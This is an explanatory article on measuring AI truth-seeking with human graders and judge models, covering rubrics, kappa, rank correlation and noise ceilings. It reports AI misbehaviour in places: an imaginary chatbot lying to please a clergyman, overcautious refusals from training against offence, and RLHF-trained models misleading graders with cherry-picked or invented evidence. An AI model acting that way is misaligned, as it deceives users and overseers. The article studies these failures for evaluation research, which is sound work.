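# Grading open-ended AI answers for truth-seeking: human graders, judge models and few-shot examples

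## What truth-seeking means and why it needs a grader

Truth-seeking, in an AI language model, is the ability to challenge its own beliefs through reasoning and revise them to fit the evidence. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text and writes text in reply. Most of what it "believes" comes from that training text, so a truth-seeking model must be able to improve on its training when it has reason to.

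Researchers mostly test models on questions with an answer key, such as exam problems, but truth-seeking matters most on questions without one. *Operationalizing Truth-Seeking in AI*, a series of posts from a project in the AI company Anthropic's Fellows research programme, starts from this problem. In January 2026 the project's researchers wrote that models could do maths, code and literature review but not good philosophy or good theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. To tell whether a model is getting better at such work, researchers need a grader to read and assess its answers. The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's answers.

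### Three replies to a question about Copernicus

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the project's main post, explains its idea of truth-seeking with an imaginary chatbot called LatGPT, which has learned from vast amounts of church text and absorbed the church's positions. In 1543, just after Copernicus has published his book, a user asks LatGPT in Latin whether Copernicus is right about heliocentrism, the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. The post gives three possible replies, each preceded by LatGPT's reasoning.

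| Reply | Reasoning | What the user reads |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | Heliocentrism is probably correct, but the user is a clergyman and the truth would probably anger him. | Heliocentrism is false. |
| Honest but not truth-seeking | Heliocentrism contradicts the Pope, so it is false. | Heliocentrism is false. |
| Honest and truth-seeking | Heliocentrism contradicts the Pope, but astronomical data are a better source than the Pope. It explains past data better; its predictive power is still an open question. | Heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. |

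The dishonest reply and the merely honest one end in the same words, but LatGPT believes those words only in the honest case. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls a system honest when it accurately reports its beliefs about the world. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea using a statement S and a belief B: a model lies when S differs from B and it intends the listener to accept S, and it is inaccurate when B itself is false. So the dishonest LatGPT lies, while the merely honest one is sincere but wrong. Telling the two apart requires some access to B. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

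Truthfulness depends on whether a statement matches the world, regardless of what the speaker believes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) counts an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. By that standard, both flat denials of heliocentrism fail, and a LatGPT that answered "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. *TruthfulQA* therefore scores informativeness separately.

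Truth-seeking concerns how a model formed its belief and whether it would give the belief up. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes truth-seeking as weighing evidence and discovering new things. The paper uses "belief" loosely, for the confidence that a model's output expresses, and leaves aside whether models believe things as people do. The truth-seeking LatGPT has the same church training as the others, but it asks which source is more reliable and what observation would settle the matter. It does not assert the modern answer, and in 1543 it would not have been justified in doing so.

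US procurement rules use "truth-seeking" in another sense. President Trump's July 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking. So does the Office of Management and Budget memo that implements it, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo, as quoted by GovExec (2025), calls for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and an admission of uncertainty where good information is lacking. These requirements apply to a model's output and are closer to truthfulness than to the ability to revise a belief.

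### Seven ways of failing

The project's definition of truth-seeking leaves open when a model should challenge its beliefs, which it can hardly do all the time. Adding "when the change is towards the truth" doesn't settle this, because the researchers would then have to define truth. They consider predictive power, agreement with some fundamental reality, and survival of attempts at falsification, but find all of these hard to measure outside fields like mathematics. So they instead list seven things that truth-seeking is not. A model could avoid all seven and still lack something nobody thought to include. The researchers end up treating truth-seeking as a cluster of loosely related abilities.

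Three of the seven call for a qualitative judge, a grader who reads the answer and forms a view of its quality.

Writers who know less than they pretend conceal their conceptual confusion by going on at length about technical details and skipping the central point they don't understand. The researchers see language models do the same with difficult questions. The opposite is to clear up confusion by asking the right questions and building the concepts that could answer them. In 1543, that might have meant separating two questions a user could have had in mind, whether Copernicus's system predicts the positions of the planets and whether the Earth actually moves.

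Models over-optimize for acceptability because they are trained not to offend. The researchers accept that this training is desirable most of the time, but it sometimes hurts the people it is meant to protect. Their example is a request to design an athletic game in which athletes of different genders perform equally well on average. Designing that game requires naming the relevant differences, and a model trained too strongly to avoid offence may refuse or be unable to name them. The opposite quality is following the evidence, though the researchers still want scrutiny of which ends are acceptable.

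Parroting common wisdom, the opposite of original thought, means applying existing ideas to a problem at length, including barely relevant ones. This is a problem for anyone building a grader because, according to the researchers, parroting impresses both human and model graders.

The remaining four failures are confirmation bias, latent sycophancy (reasoning that bends towards the user's opinion), inconsistent beliefs, and claims too vague for anyone to test. A researcher should be able to measure each of these from a pattern over many answers or a comparison between two conditions, without deciding whether any single answer is good.

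Confirmation bias shows how. A rational reasoner cannot know in advance which way the evidence will push, so the starting belief should not predict the direction of the update. He and colleagues test this with a straight-line fit:

Δb = β₁ · b_prior + β₀ + ε

b_prior is the probability the model gives a claim at the start of its reasoning, Δb is the change by the end, and ε is the error term. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall. In an invented example, a model that goes from 0.7 to 0.8 on one claim and from 0.3 to 0.2 on another has a slope of 0.5. The method uses a judge model only to measure how much confidence a passage expresses.

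To test for sycophancy, the project's researchers look at how a model's reasoning on a question with two possible answers changes when the user backs the wrong one without giving a reason. For consistency, they use mutual predictability, which is how well a model can predict each answer in a set from the others. Their test for vague claims, which checked whether a response helped a separate "predictor" model guess outside information such as web search results, failed. Different predictor models showed little agreement, and the score had zero correlation with models' ratings on LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbot answers. Vague claims could in principle be measured without a qualitative judge, but there is no working measure for them.

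### Why an answer key does not help

Exact matching compares a reply with a stored correct answer. On the Copernicus question, the dishonest reply and the merely honest reply use the same words, so they always get the same mark. That mark depends on who wrote the answer key. Both replies would pass with a churchman's key from 1543 and fail with a modern key that reads "Heliocentrism is true." The truth-seeking reply would also fail with the modern key, because "might be true" doesn't match "is true."

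Looser comparisons do not fix this method. ROUGE and BLEU, standard metrics for summaries and translations, count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. "Heliocentrism is true" and "Heliocentrism is false" share two of their three words but contradict each other. Lin and colleagues tested a metric built on ROUGE on questions that had good reference answers. On replies from the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, it matched the human label 66% of the time, while calling every answer false would have matched 63%. On the largest version, the figures were 89% and 80%. For open-ended questions without references, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered overlap metrics ineffective and a rule-based grading program extremely hard to write. The remaining option is to have a person or a model read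 and grade the answers.

### From human graders to prompted judges

TruthfulQA is an older benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin and colleagues graded all the models' answers to the main task by hand. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The largest models were generally the least truthful, but Ren and colleagues note that even larger models have since reversed this trend.

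Because hand grading is costly, Lin and colleagues also built an automated substitute, GPT-judge, by fine-tuning (further training) a mid-sized GPT-3 on roughly 22,000 combinations of a question, an answer and a true-or-false label. Their headline figure is that GPT-judge agreed with the human label 90–96% of the time on answers from model families it had not trained on, though their full results go as low as 80% for one long-form prompt.

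GPT-judge's errors are more relevant to truth-seeking than its average accuracy. It tended to misclassify qualified and indirect answers. For example, it marked as false a human's explanation that the Earth's gravity reaches the International Space Station and that the astronauts' trajectory makes them weightless. The truth-seeking reply about Copernicus is also a qualified answer. Lin and colleagues also trained GPT-judge on the same questions it would grade, and did not intend it for new ones.

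Two years later Zheng and colleagues showed that a model could judge answers without being specially trained to do so. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship, written instructions and had it grade mainly pairwise, choosing the better of two answers, or pointwise, scoring one answer on a scale. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. They also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4's pairwise choices agreed with the humans' 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Other groups kept training dedicated judges. *FairJudge* (2026) lists JudgeLM and PandaLM among them, along with judges such as Prometheus that grade by explicit written criteria.

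Zheng and colleagues, though, validated a judge of preference. They say that they combine accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure and largely neglect honesty. In one of their experiments, fine-tuning the small model LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations raised its GPT-4 grade from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The model had learned little beyond a style that the judge graded highly. A preference judge will also reward parroting if people and judges favor it.

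### Rubrics, examples and measures of agreement

A judge of truth-seeking therefore needs to know what to look for. A rubric gives the written criteria and the scale for scoring an answer. A few-shot example is a question, an answer and its grade that the researcher puts in the judge's prompt before the answer to be graded. A rubric for following the evidence might run from 1 to 5, with 1 for a reply that rests on authority alone and 5 for one that weighs its sources and states what would change its conclusion. The merely honest LatGPT's reply, including its reasoning, gets 1, and a researcher could use that graded reply as a few-shot example. If the judge reads only the final sentence, no rubric will help it tell this reply from the dishonest one.

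Whether the judge does its job is then a question of agreement with people, and two statistics recur.

Spearman's rho measures whether two graders put answers in the same order. It replaces scores by ranks. With n answers, no ties, and d for the difference between an answer's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result runs from −1, for opposite orders, to 1, for identical ones. Suppose people rank five answers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge model ranks the same answers 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Ren and colleagues compared the computing power used to train 27 models with the models' accuracy and their honesty under pressure to lie. The coefficients were 0.873 for accuracy and −0.599 for honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest. The project's researchers report a "rho" of 0.595 between their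 own judge's grades and human grades, but don't say whether it is Spearman's. One weakness of rank correlation is that a judge can mark every answer two points too low and still get a perfect rho.

Cohen's kappa suits labels better than rankings. It asks how far two graders agree beyond what chance would give them:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers the two graders agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose a person and a judge model each label 100 answers as truth-seeking or not. Both label 40 as truth-seeking and 30 as not. Only the person labels another 10 as truth-seeking, and only the judge labels the remaining 20 that way. They agree on 70 answers, so p_o is 0.70. The person labels 50% of the answers as truth-seeking and the judge 60%, so p_e is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore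 (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

The same correction is worth applying to the MT-Bench figures. Zheng and colleagues print the rate for random guessing beside their results, 50% without ties and 33% with them. Against those baselines, GPT-4's 85% agreement with people shrinks to 0.70 and its 66% to about 0.49. (This is not strictly Cohen's kappa, which takes the chance rate from the graders' own habits.)

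"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, and the project's researchers use both. Judge calibration means bringing a judge's scores into line with human grades, either by putting examples in the prompt or by correcting the scores afterwards. The researchers calibrate their judge on three human-labelled examples. Forecast calibration means that events to which a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The researchers report that this kind of calibration improved after they trained a model on forecasting questions. In 1543, the events that could test an answer to the Copernicus question were still decades away, so a judge could only have been calibrated against human grades.

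## Collecting human grades to measure against

Golden labels are the grades that researchers treat as correct. For conceptual questions, these have to come from people. The questions need to be well chosen and the rubric clear before grading starts, because statistics applied afterwards can't fix problems with either.

### Questions, rubric and graders

A researcher first looks for questions that a model can answer fluently but badly. In 1543, "Is Copernicus right?" would have been a better choice than "What does Copernicus claim?" Any model that had read his book could summarise it, but a fluent answer about whether he was right could still rest only on authority. To test a question in a small pilot, the researcher collects answers of mixed quality, adds a polished one with a known flaw in its argument, and asks a few people to grade them. The question isn't useful if every answer gets the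 same grade.

Next comes the rubric, and each point on its scale needs a description. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures bias in judge models, has a scale for completeness on which the lowest grade means that none of the necessary information is present, and the middle one means that about half is, or that the right amount is unclear. A rubric for clearing up confusion could look like this (an invented illustration):

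| Grade | Reply to "Is Copernicus right?" |
|---|---|
| 1 | Buries the difficulty under technical detail about planetary tables |
| 2 | Mentions a difficulty, then carries on as if it did not exist |
| 3 | Notices that "right" is unclear but does not say what it could mean |
| 4 | Separates predicting the planets' positions from the Earth's actually moving |
| 5 | Also explains which of the two the evidence of 1543 could settle |

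Graders should not know which model wrote an answer. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels naming a human, an AI or a mix of the two as the source biased people's judgments of fallacies more than they biased language models' judgments. Graders shouldn't see a judge model's verdict either. In a validation study for *Machine Bullshit* (2025), 300 people read an AI judge's assessments and reasoning about answers to 30 scenarios, then said whether they agreed. Majorities sided with the judge throughout, but the paper warns that seeing the reasoning probably anchored them.

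Several people then grade each answer separately and write down a reason. The reasons are worth the extra effort because they can differ even when the scores are unanimous, as they did in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate language models' answers. The graders meet to discuss their disagreements and revise the rubric only after they have finished grading. The researcher keeps the original grades, because agreement reached in a meeting is weak evidence of how far people agree on their own.

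Before tuning the judge, the researcher sets some answers aside as a test set and has people grade them under the final rubric. Any human-labelled examples for the judge's prompt come from the remaining answers. Splitting by question is safer than splitting by answer, because otherwise the judge may be tested on a question whose other answers helped to tune it.

### Criteria that change during grading

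Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people struggle to write down their criteria before applying them, which this procedure assumes they can do. They gave a tool called EvalGen to nine practitioners who worked with language models in industry, and asked them to check a model's extraction of named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, the participants marked outputs good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their marks.

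The participants' criteria kept changing, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade outputs, but worked out what those criteria were by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of these two also said twice that they had marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad.

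We can't tell from nine people doing one simple task how common drift is or how much it changes grades. But picking names out of tweets is much easier than judging whether an argument clears up a confusion, so conceptual questions probably produce at least as much drift.

Adding a criterion usually improves a rubric, but loosening one to fit what the models produce is riskier. Graders who have read fifty answers that parrot common wisdom may come to see parroting as average and give it a 3, and a judge tuned on their grades will apply the same lower standard. A pilot round reduces this risk. One participant who had picked criteria before grading anything said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. After the pilot, the researcher can freeze the rubric, have people regrade the early answers, and mix a few of them in again near the end to see whether the graders' standard has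 shifted. Grading one quality at a time also helps, since three of the nine participants struggled to keep every criterion in mind at once.

### Error, standards and defensible differences

Graders will still disagree about conceptual questions under a frozen rubric. They have no answer key, and a phrase like "clears up the confusion" leaves room for interpretation. Their own views also affect their judgment, since an argument about consciousness looks stronger to someone who already accepts its premises. In *Plausibility as Failure*, the evaluators still disagreed in the third round, after the researchers had simplified the task.

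Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness. A grader misses a flaw or misreads the scale, and changes the grade once someone points out the mistake. More time and more graders reduce such errors.

Other disagreements come from different standards. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a grade as an underlying score converted by thresholds, with one set of thresholds for people and another for the judge model. The same approach can describe a strict and a lenient human grader. Suppose both place an answer at 2.4 on the underlying scale. The lenient grader gives a 4 to anything above 2.2 and the strict one to anything above 2.6, so they give the answer a 4 and a 3 even though they think equally well of it. Shared examples or rescaling each person's grades can correct for this. Neither will help if one grader cares more about originality and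 the other about caution, in which case the researcher has to decide what the rubric is meant to reward.

Finally, one grader may think that two grades are both reasonable. For example, the truth-seeking reply says that heliocentrism might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. A grader could say that this clears up the confusion, because it turns a dispute about authority into one about evidence, or that it doesn't, because it leaves open whether good predictions would show that the Earth moves. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when researchers force graders to pick one label in such cases.

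Suppose that, of ten people, three accept only "yes", three accept only "no", and four accept both. If those four say "no" when they have to choose, the count is 3 "yes" to 7 "no". A judge model sampled ten times might accept the labels in the same proportions but choose "yes" when both are acceptable, giving 7 "yes" to 3 "no". A comparison of majority labels would mark the judge as wrong. If everyone could instead tick each label they found reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set, each label would be ticked by 70% of the people and in 70% of the judge's samples, a perfect match.

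Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered eight models, they describe a toxicity task on which the best judge, Mistral Small, ranked second to last under forced choice.

The researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments because the existing datasets held only forced choices. They varied the probability that a person who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, over the range they had measured in judge models. For the fluency of summaries, that probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the judge. The experiments are therefore good evidence that forced choice can mislead, but weaker evidence of how often it does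 so with real graders. The tasks covered properties like relevance, fluency and toxicity, and it is unclear whether the effect would be similar in size for philosophy.

Their advice is still easy to follow. A researcher can add a "maybe" option and tell graders to use it whenever both labels fit, or let them tick every grade they find reasonable. Where forced-choice grades already existed, having people grade about 100 items both ways recovered most of the benefit. The method needs a scale with separate points, such as a 1-to-5 rubric. Ticking several grades may take people more effort.

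### Two committees for the same papers

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* compares its judge's correlation of 0.595 with how far expert graders agreed on open-ended work in an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. In 2021 they picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and gave each one two area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, and twice the usual number of reviewers. They then copied each paper in the review system and split its chairs and reviewers at random into two committees, one for each copy. The committees did not know about the experiment.

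Reviewers scored papers from 1 to 10, and the analysis covers 882 papers. The two committees' average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The figure appears as "5.8" in the truth-seeking post, evidently a slip for 0.58, since a correlation cannot exceed 1.

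The committees made opposite recommendations on 203 papers, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement, which gives a kappa of about 0.34. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions, so agreement within one committee is weak evidence that a second would agree. The 2021 result was similar to that of an earlier experiment in 2014, described in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), in which the committees disagreed on 25.9% of about 170 papers.

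Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked the chairs of the disagreeing committees what had happened, and got replies about 99 of the 203 papers. In 48% of the replies, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. Some committees had missed a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other committee found. All three sources of disagreement seem to be present, although the chairs who replied may have been the more diligent ones.

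### The noise ceiling

Because people disagree, even a perfect judge would not match their grades exactly. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement it could reach. To derive it, suppose that each panel's score for an answer is a shared score T plus an error of its own:

X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂

If the errors are independent of T and of each other, and equally large on average, the two panels have only T in common. Their correlation is then the share of the variance in a panel's scores that comes from T:

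r(X₁, X₂) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)) = 0.58

A perfect judge reports T itself, without error. Its correlation with one panel is

r(T, X₁) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × (Var(T) + Var(E))) = √0.58 ≈ 0.76

The ceiling is higher than 0.58 because the judge adds no noise of its own, whereas a second panel does.

The truth-seeking judge's correlation of 0.595 with human grades is slightly above the 0.58 between two NeurIPS committees, but this doesn't show that the judge is as good as a judge can be. If its human graders were as consistent as a NeurIPS committee, its correlation with T would be 0.595/0.76, or about 0.78. One committee's correlation with T is 0.76, so the judge would be about as good a measure of T as one more committee. But the post's researchers think technical reviewing is less prone to disagreement than conceptual questions. If two panels correlated at only 0.45 on such questions,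 the ceiling on the judge's correlation with human grades would fall from 0.76 to 0.67, and the judge would be close to it. The real ceiling is unknown because the post uses NeurIPS as its reference instead of a second set of graders on its own questions.

Adding graders raises the ceiling. Averaging two panels halves the error variance, from 0.42 of the total to 0.21, which raises the ceiling to √(0.58/0.79), or about 0.86. Consistent with this, *Play Favorites* reports that judge models correlated better with people on the qualities that people agreed about more.

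### What sways human graders

The assumption most likely to fail is that graders' errors are independent. If fluent writing impresses every grader, averaging more grades won't remove the error. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* judged dense answers with many references to be good, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and sometimes rewarded fluency and length.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how badly human grading can go wrong in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model to imitate human ratings, then trains a language model to earn high scores from it. The researchers hired 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages and 10 students to check computer programs. For each task, they drew 250 questions and collected a model's outputs before and after RLHF,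 without telling the graders which was which. Each passage question had two options. The model chose one and argued for it, and the grader had three minutes to decide which was correct.

RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often. In the passage task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model was trained on ratings of that same kind of argument, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it was trained on general chatbot preferences. In the first version, the graders' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The graders reported that the models had cherry-picked or invented evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions.

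The time limit probably explains part of this. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so patient readers could find them. The models were also small by today's standards. But Wen and colleagues could count the mistakes only because their questions had an answer key. Conceptual questions have no such key, so the same mistakes would have ended up in the golden labels unnoticed.

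*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adds that trust carries over from one answer to the next. In one of its experiments, a helpful track record made a language model more persuasive but didn't help human persuaders, and the advantage of being right was clearest for the humans. These were conversations, not grading sessions, but they give a reason to shuffle answers from different models, so that a run of good answers from one model doesn't raise the next one's grade.

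Graders are also influenced by whether an answer agrees with their own views. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were sycophantic, assertive or wordy. A researcher can ask graders for their position on each question beforehand, then check whether they give higher grades to answers that agree with it.

A taste that all graders share can raise the noise ceiling, as a last invented example shows. Suppose real quality accounts for 40% of the variance in a panel's scores, a liking for fluency that all graders share for 18%, and independent error for 42%, with no correlation among the three. Two panels would correlate at 0.58. A judge that measured quality alone would correlate with a panel at √0.40, or 0.63, while a judge with the graders' exact taste for fluency would reach 0.76, so a researcher who chose the judge with the higher correlation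 would wrongly choose the one that shares the graders' bias.

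## How a judge model turns an answer into a score

A grading call is a single request to a judge model. A program assembles the prompt, the judge writes a reply, and the program extracts the score from it. In this invented example, the judge grades the truth-seeking answer about Copernicus on how well it follows the evidence.

| Part of the call | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Grade how well the answer follows the evidence. |
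| Question | Is Copernicus right about heliocentrism? |
| Answer | LatGPT's reasoning, then its reply that heliocentrism might be true |
| Rubric and scale | From 1 (rests on authority alone) to 5 (weighs its sources and states what would change its conclusion) |
| Format | Write your reasons, then a whole number on the last line. |
| Judge's reasons | The answer prefers astronomical data to the Pope's word and names future observations as the test. It does not say which observations. |
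| Judge's score | 4 |

The format line matters because a program has to find the score. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) took the last whole number in each reply and tried again if the reply did not end in a number from 1 to 10.

A prompt can also tell the judge what to ignore. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) includes a prompt for judging maths answers that tells the judge to ignore persuasive language. The prompt also tells the judge to mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, since the model may have made the result up. A truth-seeking prompt could use a similar rule, giving no credit for citing a famous philosopher unless the answer also gives the philosopher's argument.

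### What the judge gets to read

The "answer" in the prompt can be the final reply alone or the reply together with the reasoning behind it. The dishonest LatGPT and the merely deferential one give identical final replies, so the judge can only tell them apart by their reasoning.

The researcher then has to decide what the judge should grade. The dishonest LatGPT privately concluded that heliocentrism is probably correct, which is better than what the deferential LatGPT concluded. A judge that grades the reasoning might therefore give the dishonest reply the higher score, even though both models give the clergyman the same false sentence. One solution is to grade the reasoning for truth-seeking and check separately whether the reply reports its conclusion.

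The truth-seeking project's own judge seems to look at a model's reasoning. *Gym-Like Environment for LM Truth-Seeking*, the post that introduces the project's open-source software, TruthSeekingGym, describes the qualitative judgment as a check for originality, curiosity and willingness to challenge assumptions in that reasoning. But written reasoning may be incomplete, and in *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, the researchers acknowledge that a model in their sycophancy tests could have thought of something without writing it down.

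Whatever the judge reads, the human graders should read too. Otherwise a low correlation between them may only mean that they graded different texts.

### Scores or comparisons

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' maths solutions, describes pointwise scoring as particularly important where people need an absolute judgment, as in rubric-based grading. Grading for truth-seeking usually needs one too. A pairwise judge can pick the better of two answers that both just repeat common wisdom, but its verdict won't show that both are bad. Pairwise grading can also require many comparisons, since 100 answers to one question make 4,950 pairs.

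Pairwise grading is appealing because choosing between two answers seems easier than placing one on a scale. A pointwise judge can also give every answer the same score, as many models did in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026). Converted into comparisons, those scores produced only ties and a kappa of zero. Even so, the study found no significant difference between the two formats overall, and pointwise grading could do clearly better when a model varied its scores. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B reached a kappa of 0.353 with pointwise scores and 0.245 with pairwise choices.

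*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) also gives some support to pointwise scoring. It uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn people's choices between pairs of texts into a scale. Each text i has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that people choose it over text j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

On one dataset, Qwen's pointwise scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with this scale, compared with 0.85 for scores that experts gave directly. It is unclear whether a model would do as well on philosophical arguments.

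Pairwise grading doesn't remove disagreement about subjective qualities either. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), judge models that compared answers for different types of user agreed with each other 78% of the time on average, but Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two graders, was only 0.39. These figures don't show whether people would have made the same choices.

Pointwise scoring is therefore a reasonable default for truth-seeking, as long as a pilot shows that the judge uses most of the scale. If nearly every answer gets the same grade, the researcher can rewrite the rubric or switch to comparing answers in pairs.

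### One score or one per quality

An answer can follow the evidence carefully but contain no original thought, so it might get a 5 for evidence and a 1 for originality. A single overall score of 3 would hide that difference, and a model trained on such scores could raise them by improving whichever quality was easier. Separate scores also let the researcher compare the judge's scores with human graders' scores on each quality, since the judge may grade one well and another poorly.

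Grading each quality separately costs more because it takes one call per quality. Asking for all the scores in one call is cheaper, but the judge then writes them in sequence, so a high first score may raise the later ones. An overall score makes sense if human graders gave only overall scores, or if the researcher wants to trade one quality against another.

Naming a specific quality in the prompt can make a judge more accurate. Lail and Markham tested this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which the judge scores four answers to each question from 1 to 10 and should give the best one the highest score. To a general prompt about helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, they added one sentence suited to the type of question. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. Most of the gain came from maths, up 12 percentage points, and safety,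 up 3.3. Changes in factuality and relevance were within the margin of error. For maths, the added sentence was an instruction to check whether each step was correct. That is more definite than an instruction to look for original thought, so truth-seeking criteria may help less.

### Reasons before or after the score

A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so reasons written after the score can only justify it. Writing the reasons first lets the judge model work through the argument before it gives a score. This order makes more sense for a long philosophical answer, where the flaw may be one missing step.

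Asking for the score before the reasons takes less compute, because the program can stop the judge after one number. It also prevents a fluent but mistaken argument from influencing the score. In either order, the reasons help researchers find errors, although they may not be the true cause of the score.

### One sample or several

Judge models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a 3 on one call and a 4 on the next. Suppose the chances of a 3, a 4 and a 5 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The most likely score is 3, but the expected score is

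E = Σ s · p(s) = 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 3.6

A researcher can calculate this directly if the model's provider reveals the probability of each possible next word. Otherwise, they can sample several scores and average them. In this example, averaging eight samples gives a standard error of about 0.23.

Token probabilities show how likely the judge is to give each score, and getting them takes only one call to the model. They are less convenient when the judge writes its reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on those particular reasons. Different reasons might have led to a different score, so the researcher would still have to sample the reasons several times.

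Lail and Markham, who work at the company Composo AI, measured how much averaging helps on 1,753 RewardBench 2 questions. These are their results for GPT-5.4:

| Judge design | Accuracy | Ties | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 71.7% | 20.4% | 1 |
| One sample, added criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | about 1 |
| Average of eight | 81.5% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Average of eight, added criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 5.3 |

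They counted every tie as an error, which explains much of the gain. With one sample, the judge was right on 71.7% of questions, tied on 20.4% and picked a wrong answer on 7.9%. Averaging eight samples broke most of the ties, more often in favour of the right answer than a wrong one, but wrong picks rose to 14.0%.

Most of the benefit came from the first three samples. Smaller models gained more than large ones. GPT-5.4 mini, with eight samples and the added criterion, matched the full model's 81.5% at about a quarter of the cost. The variance of a smaller judge's scores across samples was a poor predictor of which questions the judge got wrong, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

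RewardBench 2 has known best answers, so these figures don't measure how much averaging would help a judge that grades truth-seeking. Averaging should still reduce random variation in the scores and so improve their correlation with human grades. It won't remove a bias, because a judge that overrates fluent parroting will probably do so in all eight samples.

### The truth-seeking project's judge

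*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested about a dozen scaffolded judges, whose model calls follow a set procedure instead of a single plain prompt. The judges were prompted to assess whether answers clear up confusion, follow the evidence and show original thought. One design, based on debate, stood out: after calibration on three human-labelled examples, its scores had a correlation of 0.595 with human grades on a curated set of hard conceptual questions.

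That is close to the agreement between two NeurIPS committees, but below the 0.76 noise ceiling that would apply if the project's graders were as consistent as those committees.

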